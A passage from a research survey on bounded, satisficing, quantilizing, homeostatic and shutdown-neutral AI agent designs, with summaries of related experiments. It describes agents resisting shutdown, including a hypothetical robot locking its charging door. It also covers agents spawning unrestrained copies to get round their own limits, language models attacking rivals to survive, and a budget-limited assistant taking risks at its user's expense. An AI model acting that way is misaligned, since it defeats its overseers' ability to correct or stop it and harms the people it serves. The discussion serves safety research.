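A more capable agent may be able to get around the design. A commenter on Pihlakas's proposal imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It is too lazy to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. Having other needs would not prevent this, because the original could attend to them while its copy built the fortress.

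Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but may not be sufficient. He denied that the copy would have no downside, because its maker would still be responsible for it and should count any harm that building it did to the maker's other needs. He added that people who order 100 paperclips usually collect them, so the task does not require the bin to stay full.

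His reply covers only harms that affect one of the agent's needs. If the fortress displaces a village and none of the agent's needs concerns the village, the agent has no reason to restrain its copy. Another commenter recommended the design for agents that are about as intelligent and fast as people and cannot copy themselves in large numbers, so the objection still applies to more capable agents. Pihlakas also warns that designers may choose bad targets, and that an outsider could manipulate the agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range.

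### A range for expected utility

Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers tend to become maximizers. His 2017 *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes an exception, the doubly bounded satisficer. This agent has a utility function *U* and two limits, *q* and *r*, and chooses actions that keep its expected utility between them. Becoming a maximizer of *U* would usually raise its expected utility above *r*, so it has a reason not to become one.

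In the backup-site example, a range from 75 to 80 percent permits two sites, which give a 77.9 percent chance of survival, but not three, which give 88.2 percent. Unlike a threshold, the range makes extra safety unacceptable, so it bounds risk.

Whether such an agent gathers more resources to make sure it stays in range depends on what the range applies to. If it applies to expected utility, two sites fully meet the requirement, and more resources would not make that more certain, because expected utility already accounts for the 22.1 percent chance of death. The agent does have a reason to gather more if the range applies to the outcome. Suppose a robot maximizes expected utility, and its utility is 1 if its battery ends the day between 70 and 90 percent and 0 otherwise. This robot is a capped maximizer, so every additional guard on the power line raises its expected utility.

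A range for expected utility still allows gambles, as a threshold does. If the robot's utility is its percentage charge and its range is 75 to 85, it could accept an 80 percent chance of a full battery and a 20 percent chance of an empty one.

Armstrong used a small game to show that his agent need not be maximizing anything. The agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses one as its utility. If its target range for expected utility is close to 1/2, it can choose at random. If the range is close to 2/3, it must nearly always take the larger number, as a maximizer would. Between these cases, it could take the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise choose at random. Armstrong gives the expected utility of this policy as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48. Both numbers exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the larger then averages 5/6. Both are below 1/2 another quarter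 of the time, and a random choice then averages 1/4. In the remaining half of cases, a random choice averages 1/2. The correction doesn't affect his point, because no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to behave this way.

The range does not limit how an agent stays within it. An agent could build five backup sites, which give it a 96.9 percent chance of surviving, and then accept a separate 20 percent risk of destruction to lower that chance to 77.5 percent. It would still be in range, but it would have displaced five villages instead of two.

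Reapplying the range later causes a different problem. An agent with two sites that survives for 20 years has an 81.9 percent chance of lasting the remaining 80. If it checks that chance against the same range, the chance is now too high, and the agent must take on extra risk to lower it. It avoids this if it applies the range once, to a complete strategy, and then keeps to that strategy.

Armstrong claims only that his agent does not become a maximizer directly, and he doesn't think the design is directly useful for anything. He notes that in a world without uncertainty, the agent could turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, one that is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. If that successor later faced uncertainty, it would start taking extra steps to become more certain of being inside the range, like the robot with the guards.

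### Sampling from what people do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from the mid-2010s, limits how far an agent departs from behaviour its designers already trust. The designers supply a base distribution *P*, which gives each possible action a probability. They might estimate it from records of what human workers do. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

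The probabilities in the top group add up to *q*, so the agent divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action *x* in the group then has probability *P*(*x*)/*q*, and an action outside it has probability 0. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to *P*. The agent's probability *Q*(*x*) of choosing any action *x* is at most *P*(*x*)/*q*.

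Now let *c*(*x*) be the harm that action *x* does, where no harm is negative. Then

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ Σ (*P*(*x*)/*q*)*c*(*x*) = E_P[*c*]/*q*.

The agent's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, the agent chooses a plan with a base probability of one in a million at most one time in ten thousand, even if the plan ranks highest and a maximizer would therefore always choose it.

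For this limit to hold, the designers need to know only that the base distribution does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour offer little guidance for situations that no person has been in, and they include some of the harm that people do.

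A quantilizer has none of the four bounds unless they are implicit in its base distribution. If the workers in the records built two backup sites and almost never fifty, the quantilizer will rarely build fifty. The limit also covers sub-agents, but only if the people in the records seldom wrote programs that maximize without restraint, because writing such a program is also an action with a base probability.

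Repeated choices weaken the protection. If an agent has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of choosing a disastrous plan each time, it has about a 63 percent chance of choosing one at least once in 10,000 independent choices. A person acting at the base rate would have about a 1 percent chance over the same number of choices.

Quantilizing each step separately gives weaker protection against plans with several unusual steps. Suppose a plan has three steps, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. The whole plan then has a base probability of one in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step with *q* = 0.01 can take each with a probability of up to one in ten, so it can carry out the whole plan with a probability of up to one in a thousand. If it quantilizes complete plans instead, the limit is one in ten million. But the number of complete plans grows exponentially with their length,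 so an agent in a complicated environment soon has too many to rank.

Greater safety also reduces performance. Setting *q* = 1 reproduces the base distribution, while smaller values allow better results but weaken the guarantee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers optimizing less strongly, on the idea that finding a way to cheat the reward takes more search than finding the intended behaviour. It concludes that this would probably not be worth the lost performance, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. It is more favourable to training agents only on outcomes within a short horizon, which resembles a bound on time and leaves short-term performance intact.

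### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies agents that try to fulfill an aspiration set by the designer rather than maximize an objective. The aspiration might be a target for the expected total of some quantity, which the agent tries to meet exactly.

In each state, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach. It then picks one action expected to yield too little and another expected to yield too much, and chooses between them at random so that the average is right. If its aspiration is *e*, and the actions are expected to yield *e*⁻ and *e*⁺, it takes the higher-yielding one with probability

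*p* = (*e* − *e*⁻)/(*e*⁺ − *e*⁻).

If a robot has a target of 8 units of charge and can use a slow charger that gives 6 or a fast one that gives 12, it will use the fast one a third of the time. After each action, the agent rescales its aspiration to fit what is possible in the new state. The project proved that this procedure meets any target that is feasible at the start, if the agent's model of the world is correct.

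The target may also be an interval, which makes the agent resemble Armstrong's. But the SatisfIA researchers also address his design's weakness, which concerns how the agent reaches its target. Many policies usually meet the same target, so they prefer ones that score well on general safety measures, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings or how much disorder it could cause. The target can therefore limit level or risk, and the safety criteria limit what the agent does to others. Each task also ends, and the agent is then inactive until someone gives it another.

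The design relies heavily on its safety criteria to prevent extreme outcomes, because a target for the expected value alone permits them. An agent told to restore the climate's pre-industrial average temperature could meet that target in expectation by tossing a suitably weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

Simple criteria for preventing extreme actions can also fail. The researchers considered an agent that wants 14 apples within a week and can collect at most six a day. One rule made it collect six on each of the first two days. Another made it wait for four days, after which it had to rush. Adding the two rules together still made it collect six on the first day, because both covered only one step ahead. The researchers have since proposed criteria that cover more steps, but they warn against strictly minimizing any of them, because a safety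 measure that leaves something out would be another badly specified objective.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several targets at once, so a designer could set separate targets for charge, temperature and work done. With only one target, a small change makes the algorithm behave like a quantilizer.

The design has two large gaps. An agent could meet its own target while causing another agent to maximize, and the researchers have set that problem aside for now. They also assume that engineers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, which excludes systems made of a single large neural network.

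*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an agent whose goal is to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent maximizes softly, so it is more likely to take better actions but never certain to. Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow orders, accept correction and protect itself from harm. Its survival drive would be instrumental, and the drive's strength would depend on how much the agent's survival helped people.

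### No preference about how long to run

All these designs leave an agent with some reason to survive. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), instead proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Such agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. A POST-agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer when both trajectories last ten steps, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one.

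Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley needs the agent to lack a preference between a short life and a long one, however much either is improved. Ordinary indifference would not be enough, because one extra paperclip in the long life would make the agent prefer that one, and it might then resist shutdown. He points out that people show a more limited lack of preference of this kind. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

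He proves that POST and some further conditions imply what he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, this means the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the length of its life. In the following example with made-up numbers, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or give up one paperclip to block it.

| Action | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
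|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 50% | 10 | 50% | 20 | 15 |
| Block the button | 10% | 9 | 90% | 19 | 18 |

A maximizer blocks the shutdown button. A neutral agent gives each trajectory length the same weight whichever action it considers. Blocking the button would lose it a paperclip at both lengths, so it leaves the button alone, even though it wants only paperclips. This is why Thornley regards Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) as a safeguard for agents whose goals have turned out wrong.

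Neutrality about shutdown doesn't limit how many resources the agent wants while it runs. It may also remove useful self-maintenance. A neutral robot has no reason to interrupt its work to recharge if an empty battery counts as shutdown. It will recharge if an empty battery counts only as a temporary obstacle, because recharging then lets it do more.

Omohundro expected agents to repair inconsistent preferences because others could exploit the inconsistencies. Gaps in preferences carry a similar risk, since a series of trades may lead an agent to pay for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but his argument requires only that agents can learn to do it.

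Researchers can train an agent not to favor longer trajectories by reducing its reward each time it repeats a trajectory length within a series of attempts. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) found that this worked for simple agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

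Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In gridworlds they had not seen before, the networks chose between lengths fairly evenly, scoring about 0.75 on a measure where 1 means even odds. They also collected 11 to 18 percent more of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did.

Cullen and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. They then tested the models on 500 questions of a new kind, which included an option that made a longer run more likely but gave a lower score at every run length. Training reduced the average probability of choosing this option from 62 to 30 percent in Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent in Llama. The option was the most likely choice on more than half of the questions before training and on almost none afterwards.

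In a control test, delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have chosen to delay it. Qwen tended to do so, but Llama still tended not to. Llama had apparently learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, not only when doing so would lower its score.

These were hypothetical choices, and the models had no work to interrupt. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which inserts a shutdown request into the record of an agent's work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop.

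Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral one presses it half the time, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the game length it chose. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Outside simple games, an agent can rarely guarantee a particular length, so a neutral agent would seldom have to choose at random. But it would still refuse to give up anything to keep running, even when its owner would want it to.

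Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to continue, yet prefer to stop once someone asks. A request also suggests that people have noticed a danger, which gives an agent that cares about the outcome another reason to comply. Thornley's case for POST concerns agents that don't learn to comply in this way. Caring about what people want is complicated to teach, whereas trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts and reward the agent accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether neutrality survives in new situations better than obedience does.

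POST offers no guarantee about sub-agents either. If building one would help at every trajectory length, the agent will build it. The team replies that exact copies would also be neutral, that a capable copy without neutrality would probably need new training, and that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide the attempt.

### A robot told to power down

Consider a robot that maintains the pumps in a waterworks and has to keep itself charged. Its operators have bought a newer machine and tell the old one to shut down for good. It can obey, or it can lock the charging room door and keep working.

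With Pihlakas's squared penalties and a target charge of 80 percent, the robot's choice depends on whether penalties continue after shutdown. If its charge is usually five points off target, it incurs a penalty of 25 per period. If penalties stop at shutdown, the robot gains by obeying, and would have gained by powering down even before the order. If they continue while the unused battery drains to zero, the penalty rises to 6,400 per period, which gives the robot a strong reason to lock the door. The designer could add a penalty for ignoring orders, but it would have to exceed 6,375 per period. The designer could instead have the order change the target charge to zero. A robot that expected this change would have no reason to prevent the order, though it might have a small reason to provoke it.

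Armstrong's range produces stranger behaviour. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it is still running in a year and 0 otherwise, and it accepts only options with an expected utility between 0.75 and 0.80. Obeying a shutdown order has an expected utility of 0, so the robot must look for a form of resistance that works 75 to 80 percent of the time and reject one that works 95 percent of the time. If the designer gives obedient shutdown a utility of 1, obeying becomes too good to accept. A utility of 0.78 would make obeying acceptable, but the robot could still choose a form of resistance with a 78 percent chance of success.

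A quantilizer would do better here if its base distribution came from people who had operated the robot by remote control. If they had obstructed one power-down order in a million, then with *q* = 0.01 the robot would obstruct at most one in ten thousand. Repetition matters little for a single robot, which receives its final order only once, but in a fleet of 10,000 the chance that at least one would obstruct its order could be 63 percent. The records would also have to include permanent shutdowns, since operators who switch a robot off every evening expect to see it again in the morning. A base distribution drawn from people's responses to threats to their own lives would be much worse, because people often fight back.

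An aspiration-based robot might have a target for the number of pumps it services in a week. Suppose it has serviced eight when the shutdown order arrives, could reach 20 by locking the door, and now aims for an average of 14. Obeying yields too few and resisting too many, so it would lock the door with probability (14 − 8)/(20 − 8), or one half. If these were its only two actions, a safety criterion that merely favoured obedience would not change this probability, because no other mixture of the two averages 14. The designer could instead remove door-locking from the list of actions before the robot works out what it can achieve. The robot would then obey, because eight would be its only feasible total, but the designer would have to anticipate that it might lock the door.

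## Experiments with simulated agents that have bodily needs

An agent that learns by trial and error may fail to satisfy the drive its designer gave it, or may satisfy it in an unexpected way. Researchers have therefore built simulated agents that need food, water or energy, and recorded what they learn to do. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) describes several early attempts, including a learning program by Konidaris and Barto that balanced several nutrients. In most of these projects, the designers supplied the reward. The paper warns that a poorly designed reward may cause serious trouble when an agent has to learn for days or months.

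### A reward for restoring balance

Another approach is to calculate the reward from the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed this as a theory of how animals learn, and later work on artificial agents has taken it up. They describe the body *H* as a list of variables *hᵢ*, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point *sᵢ*. The drive is the distance between the body and its set points:

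*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows. If an action changes the body by *K*, its reward is the fall in the drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*).

The reward for eating depends on how hungry the animal is. If energy is the only variable, with a set point of 10, and *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the squared distance from 10. A meal adds 2 units. An animal at 6 that eats moves to 8, and its drive falls from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. At 8, the same meal gives a reward of 4. At 10, it moves the animal to 12 and raises the drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4.

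Pihlakas's formula in the previous section penalizes an agent at every step it is off target, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's agent is rewarded or penalized only when its distance from the target changes.

### Why the agent has to discount

Under this reward, an agent that values all future rewards equally has no reason to avoid near-starvation, as long as it eats enough later. Suppose its energy is at 6, and it can either eat two meals right away and reach 10, or first let its energy drop to 4 and then eat three. The first option yields 12 + 4 = 16. The second yields −20 + 20 + 12 + 4, which is also 16. The reward for regaining energy cancels the penalty for losing it, so the total depends only on where the agent's energy starts and ends.

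With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first course is worth 15.6 and the second about 10.6, because the early loss now counts for more than the later recovery. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this holds generally. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start, the discounted rewards add up to

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + ...).

The agent can't change *D*₀, so when γ is below 1 it gets the most reward by minimizing the discounted sum of its later drives, which amounts to staying in balance.

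The proof holds for any discount factor γ below 1, including 0.999, so discounting does not by itself make the agent short-sighted. Here it makes the agent correct an imbalance promptly.

The proof compares only trajectories that end with the body at its set point, so it doesn't cover death. If death ended the accumulation of reward, a hungry agent would have a reason to live until it had eaten, but a full agent would have no reason to stay alive. A full agent starts with *D*₀ = 0, so its total reward can never rise above zero, and it would do better to die than to get hungry again. A designer who wanted the agent to survive would have to add a reward for living or a penalty for dying, which would bring the difficulties described earlier.

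### What the simulated animals learned

Keramati and Gutkin tested whether the reward could teach an agent to act before a need arose. In an older experiment, rats received a signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to warm themselves at the signal, and the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, agents could either start a warming response at the signal or do nothing, and they learned to start it. Warming early reduced their total deviation from normal temperature, so they needed no separate drive for foresight.

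The simulated agents also learned to avoid risk, coming to prefer a compartment with steady food to one with variable food. With the numbers used above, an animal at 6 gets a reward of 12 from a guaranteed meal of 2 units. A gamble with equal chances of no food and 4 units provides the same amount of food on average, but its reward is either 0 or 16, which averages 8. The model has no food level below which the animal dies, so it can't reproduce the energy-budget rule's prediction that a bird about to starve will gamble.

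Other simulations tested whether agents would stray into dangerous states while learning. One agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents stayed within these limits because each step away from the set point brought a small punishment, and they seldom took many such steps before turning back. They would not learn in this way to avoid a danger that comes without gradual warning, such as an operator's off-switch.

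When an agent has several needs, *n* and *m* determine how those needs interact. Keramati and Gutkin chose *n* larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1, partly because a strong need then weakens the others, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an agent that is 2 units short of water and has no other need reduces its drive by 4 when it drinks its fill. If it is also 3 units short of food, drinking its fill reduces its drive by only about 0.85, from 9.85 to 9.

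This could matter for safety. If a designer added "people are unharmed" as another variable, and an action moved it 2 units from its set point, the action would add 4 to the penalty for an agent whose needs were met but only 0.85 for a hungry one. Under the sum of squared gaps that Pihlakas proposes, it would add 4 in both cases, because hunger does not affect the penalties for other variables.

### When a treat overrides satiety

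Some foods are so rich in fat, sugar or salt that animals keep eating them when full. Keramati and Gutkin modelled this by adding a bonus *T* that did not depend on hunger to the reward for each meal. Simulated agents that began 50 units below their set point returned to it with ordinary food but settled above it with the rich food.

With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). If a meal adds 2 units (*K*) and carries a bonus of 8 (*T*), an agent with a set point of 10 behaves as if its set point were 12. Halving the nutrients in each meal doubles this shift.

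The agent still stops, but only because the penalty for excess grows faster and faster. If the drive were the plain distance from the set point, every meal beyond 10 would bring a penalty of 2 and a bonus of 8, and the agent would never stop eating. A robot that got a small reward for each unit of charge could overcharge in the same way. Whether it did so slightly or without limit would depend on the shape of its penalty as well as its set point.

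### Neural networks in small worlds

Keramati and Gutkin's agents had few states and actions to learn. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines homeostatic rewards with deep neural networks to study eating over long periods.

Pihlakas (2025), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested how well standard deep-learning agents handle bounded needs. The agents move on a grid with 25 usable squares. He trained networks with three common algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, for about a million steps per trial, then tested them on layouts they had not seen. For comparison, he ran an agent that moved at random and one that followed rules he wrote by hand. The table gives the average scores, with only the best trained network shown for each task.

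| Task | Random | Best trained network | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Eat and avoid dangerous squares | −1.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Eat and avoid roaming predators | −3.8 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Keep food in a healthy range | −90.8 | −90.7 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | 16.1 |
| The same, and collect gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | 16.7 |
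| The same, and collect gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | 16.8 |
| Eat without exhausting food that regrows | 9.0 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Share one food square with another agent | −87.5 | −81.8 | 41.5 |

DQN networks mastered the first three tasks, where more food was always better. When too much food was as bad as too little, no network did appreciably better than chance, although the handwritten rules show that the task is solvable. Using the same layout in training and testing raised the best score for keeping food in range to −72.9, still far below the handwritten rules' score.

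The average scores don't distinguish overeating from starvation, so they don't establish that the networks were greedy. Some A2C networks scored exactly −92.75 with one need on a fixed layout and exactly twice that, −185.5, with two. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that Pihlakas ran once on each task, got the same two scores on changing layouts. Agents that left every need unmet throughout would be expected to score this way. The reward may also have been hard to learn from, because an agent that takes one bite while starving is still penalized for being hungry, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's reward function would reward the bite immediately.

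Greed is a better explanation in the task with regrowing food, where eating too fast leaves nothing to regrow. The random agent did best because it was slow to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. The handwritten rules scored much lower because they gave too little weight to sustainability.

Average scores can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas reports cases where DQN performed notably well in 95 percent of trials but failed badly in the other 5 percent.

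### A body to maintain and options to gain

An agent without a reward signal may still seek more. *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a self-preserving agent that plans without one. Its energy, possessions and other internal conditions are states that change as it acts, and each can have a floor or a ceiling. Some states are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them, and an agent whose body enters one has in effect died.

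The agent chooses between goals by comparing its *empowerment* before and after pursuing each one. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's choices have over its future states. In the simplest case, where every action has a predictable result, an agent that can reach *k* different states has an empowerment of log₂ *k* bits. A robot with enough charge to reach any of 8 rooms has 3 bits. If recharging lets it reach 64 rooms, its empowerment rises to 6 bits, a gain of 3. A dead robot can reach only one state, so its empowerment is zero.

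The robot's need for charge is satiable, since charging a full battery gives it access to no new rooms. But each key that doubles the number of rooms it can reach is worth another bit, however full the battery is. Ringstrom's agent therefore combines a satiable bodily need with a search for control that ends only when there are no more options to gain. If its model of the world included an off-switch, the agent would treat being switched off permanently the same as death.

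The design avoids adding up rewards, but it still picks the plan with the greatest gain in empowerment, which is what matters for resource acquisition. Some commentators nonetheless take it as evidence that capable agents need not maximize expected utility. Heitzig and Potham's agent, which seeks to increase people's power, would have less reason to gather power for itself.

### Gambling with someone else's losses

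An agent with no survival drive may acquire one if running out of resources ends its work. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) analysed this case in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, using a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, the payoffs are also added to a budget, and the agent must stop permanently when the budget reaches zero.

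An agent with a budget of *b* can't lose more than *b*, so it treats a payoff *R* as the larger of *R* and −*b*. Any further loss falls on the principal, the person or company it works for. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant estimates how satisfied a user is, and the user ends the conversation if satisfaction runs out. The assistant has three options:

| Option | Possible payoffs | True average | Average to an agent with a budget of 10 |
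|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left, the assistant gives the extreme answer, even though the moderate answer is better for the user. It counts only the first 10 points of any loss, so it chooses the answer that is less likely to cause a loss.

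A long future changes the assistant's choice. Suppose surviving the round is worth *V* in later rewards, whichever answer the assistant gives. Asking for detail is then worth 1 + *V*, and the extreme answer 9 + 0.95*V*, so asking is better once *V* exceeds 160. In practice, a larger budget also has some value for the future, so the switch requires a longer future. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared different horizons, the agent stopped choosing the risky action once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

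An agent that is short of resources may take excessive risks near the end of its task and be overly cautious when it has a long time left. Either can hurt the principal, who may have wanted the moderate option. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget, the agent takes the option with the best average outcome, regardless of its chance of survival. The budget needed for this shrinks as the end of the task approaches, so an agent with more time left may need a larger reserve before survival stops affecting its choices.

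Increasing the penalty for disasters from −100 to −1,000 makes no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10. The principal has to make a safe alternative more attractive, for example by raising the reward for asking from 1 to more than 9. This works because asking never leads to the same outcomes as the extreme answer. When every option shares outcomes with the dangerous one, changing the rewards may not be enough to stop the assistant from choosing it.

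These are results about perfectly rational agents with one resource and known probabilities, and they don't show how often trained systems behave this way.

### Survival and ethics in a text adventure

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) makes the conflict between an agent's survival and other people's interests more explicit, using a game built around the language model GPT-4o. In each scene, GPT-4o describes a danger and offers four choices. It also decides which choices are fatal and rates how ethical each one is. Three kinds of player estimated their chances of surviving each choice: a neural network improved by simulated evolution, a similar network trained by statistical inference, and GPT-4o itself. They played 1,500 scenes of increasing danger, then a test of 300 scenes at mixed danger levels.

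An early version of the study concluded that the players abandoned ethics for survival as danger increased. Waldner and Miikkulainen then redesigned the game, and the results they reported in July 2025 did not support that conclusion. The correlation between danger and ethical score was 0.074 for the evolved network and 0.030 for the other network, neither distinguishable from zero. For GPT-4o it was 0.117, so its choices were very slightly more ethical in more dangerous scenes.

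The paper still warns that optimizing for survival can produce unethical agents, and calls the second network's behaviour antisocial. That network's exploitative and apathetic choices correlated with survival, but only weakly (0.15 and 0.12, respectively). Cruel choices were associated with death for both that network and GPT-4o.

The game is a weak test of either conclusion. Under its instructions, the storyteller had to offer ethical choices that were generally harder to reconcile with survival when danger was high, so those instructions might have caused any decline in ethics. The scoring chart gives selfishness 0 out of 100 and altruism 98, and is explicitly meant to score self-preserving behaviour low, which blurs the difference between saving oneself and harming others. GPT-4o also wrote the scenes, decided who died and judged the ethics, so it may have succeeded as a player partly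 because its choices matched its own judgements. Cruelty may lead to death in the game because cruel characters tend to be punished in stories.

### The case for vulnerable machines

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that must keep their bodies within the range in which they can function. Soft materials full of sensors would let such a robot detect damage and strain. Man and Damasio argued that this vulnerability could give a machine something like feelings, a motive of its own, and a way to evaluate its actions in situations its designers did not foresee. They also suggested that a robot would behave sociably if its feelings were tied to those of others.

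Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, argues that much of human creativity, industriousness and morality comes from the effort to postpone death. He thinks it is unclear whether machines could have these qualities without aiming to preserve themselves.

Keramati and Gutkin's simulations give the proposal some support, because a reward based on bodily balance was enough to teach agents to prepare for a predictable disturbance. Pihlakas's results suggest that needs alone do not make an agent competent. His networks had bodies with needs and received signals from those bodies, but still failed to feed themselves properly in a world of 25 squares. Softer bodies and richer senses might help, but these experiments did not include them.

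The social part of the proposal has less support. In the survival bandit, an agent close to ruin is more willing to impose losses on others when it has little time left. In the food-sharing task, most trained networks did no better than chance on new layouts, even though agents earned points whenever they let the other agent eat. Some did much better on a fixed layout, with one averaging −3.6 against −87.6 for random movement. These results suggest that concern for others would have to come from a separate part of the design, since an agent's own needs don't supply it. They don't refute Man and Damasio, who wanted the machine to feel for others as well as for itself.

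### What the worlds leave out

Few of these simulated worlds let an agent do the things that make self-preservation dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin's agents can store energy only in their bodies, where too much is punished. Pihlakas's agents can collect unlimited gold but can't spend it on safety, and they can move away from a predator but can't lock it out. An agent in the survival bandit can build up a reserve but can't remove the threat of termination. If a world has no storage, an agent's failure to stockpile there isn't evidence of moderation.

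Suppose such options existed and one of Keramati and Gutkin's agents were at its set point of 10, with a 1 percent chance in each period of a shortage that briefly reduced its energy to 4. Under their formulas, a shortage would raise its drive to 36, so its average drive would be 0.36 and its expected total reward would be −0.36. A pantry outside its body that halved the chance of a shortage would raise the total to −0.18, and a second would raise it to −0.09. As with the backup sites, each further pantry would still help an agent that is already full, so the agent might keep adding them unless doing so reduced its reward.

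A few studies give agents more dangerous options. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language models in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. When energy was running out, each of two agents could share its energy or attack the other to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, but in 17 percent when the instructions presented the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either description, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. The agents were also close to death, so the results don't show whether a well-fed agent would remove a rival in advance.

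Pihlakas plans tests closer to the problem. In one, an agent could sometimes seize a better reward at another agent's expense. In another, an agent could create two ready-made types of helper, one that shares its bounded goals and one that optimizes without limit, and would have to learn to create only the first. This second test would show whether an agent with bounded needs can recognize a dangerous helper, but not whether it would devise one itself to guard its food.

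## Language models tested for moderation and self-preservation

A language model has no battery or stomach, so researchers who want to test it for a satiable drive have to describe the need in words. They can test whether the model can keep to a bounded goal that somebody else sets, such as holding a number near 100. They can also test whether it tends to protect itself, and whether it stops once it is safe. These are separate questions, because a model could hold the number perfectly and still resist replacement, or fail to hold it without having any interest in its own survival.

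### Holding a level near its target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep to a bounded goal. Their tasks include the bodily needs from Pihlakas's gridworlds but not the map, so a model only has to read a few numbers and reply with one or two.

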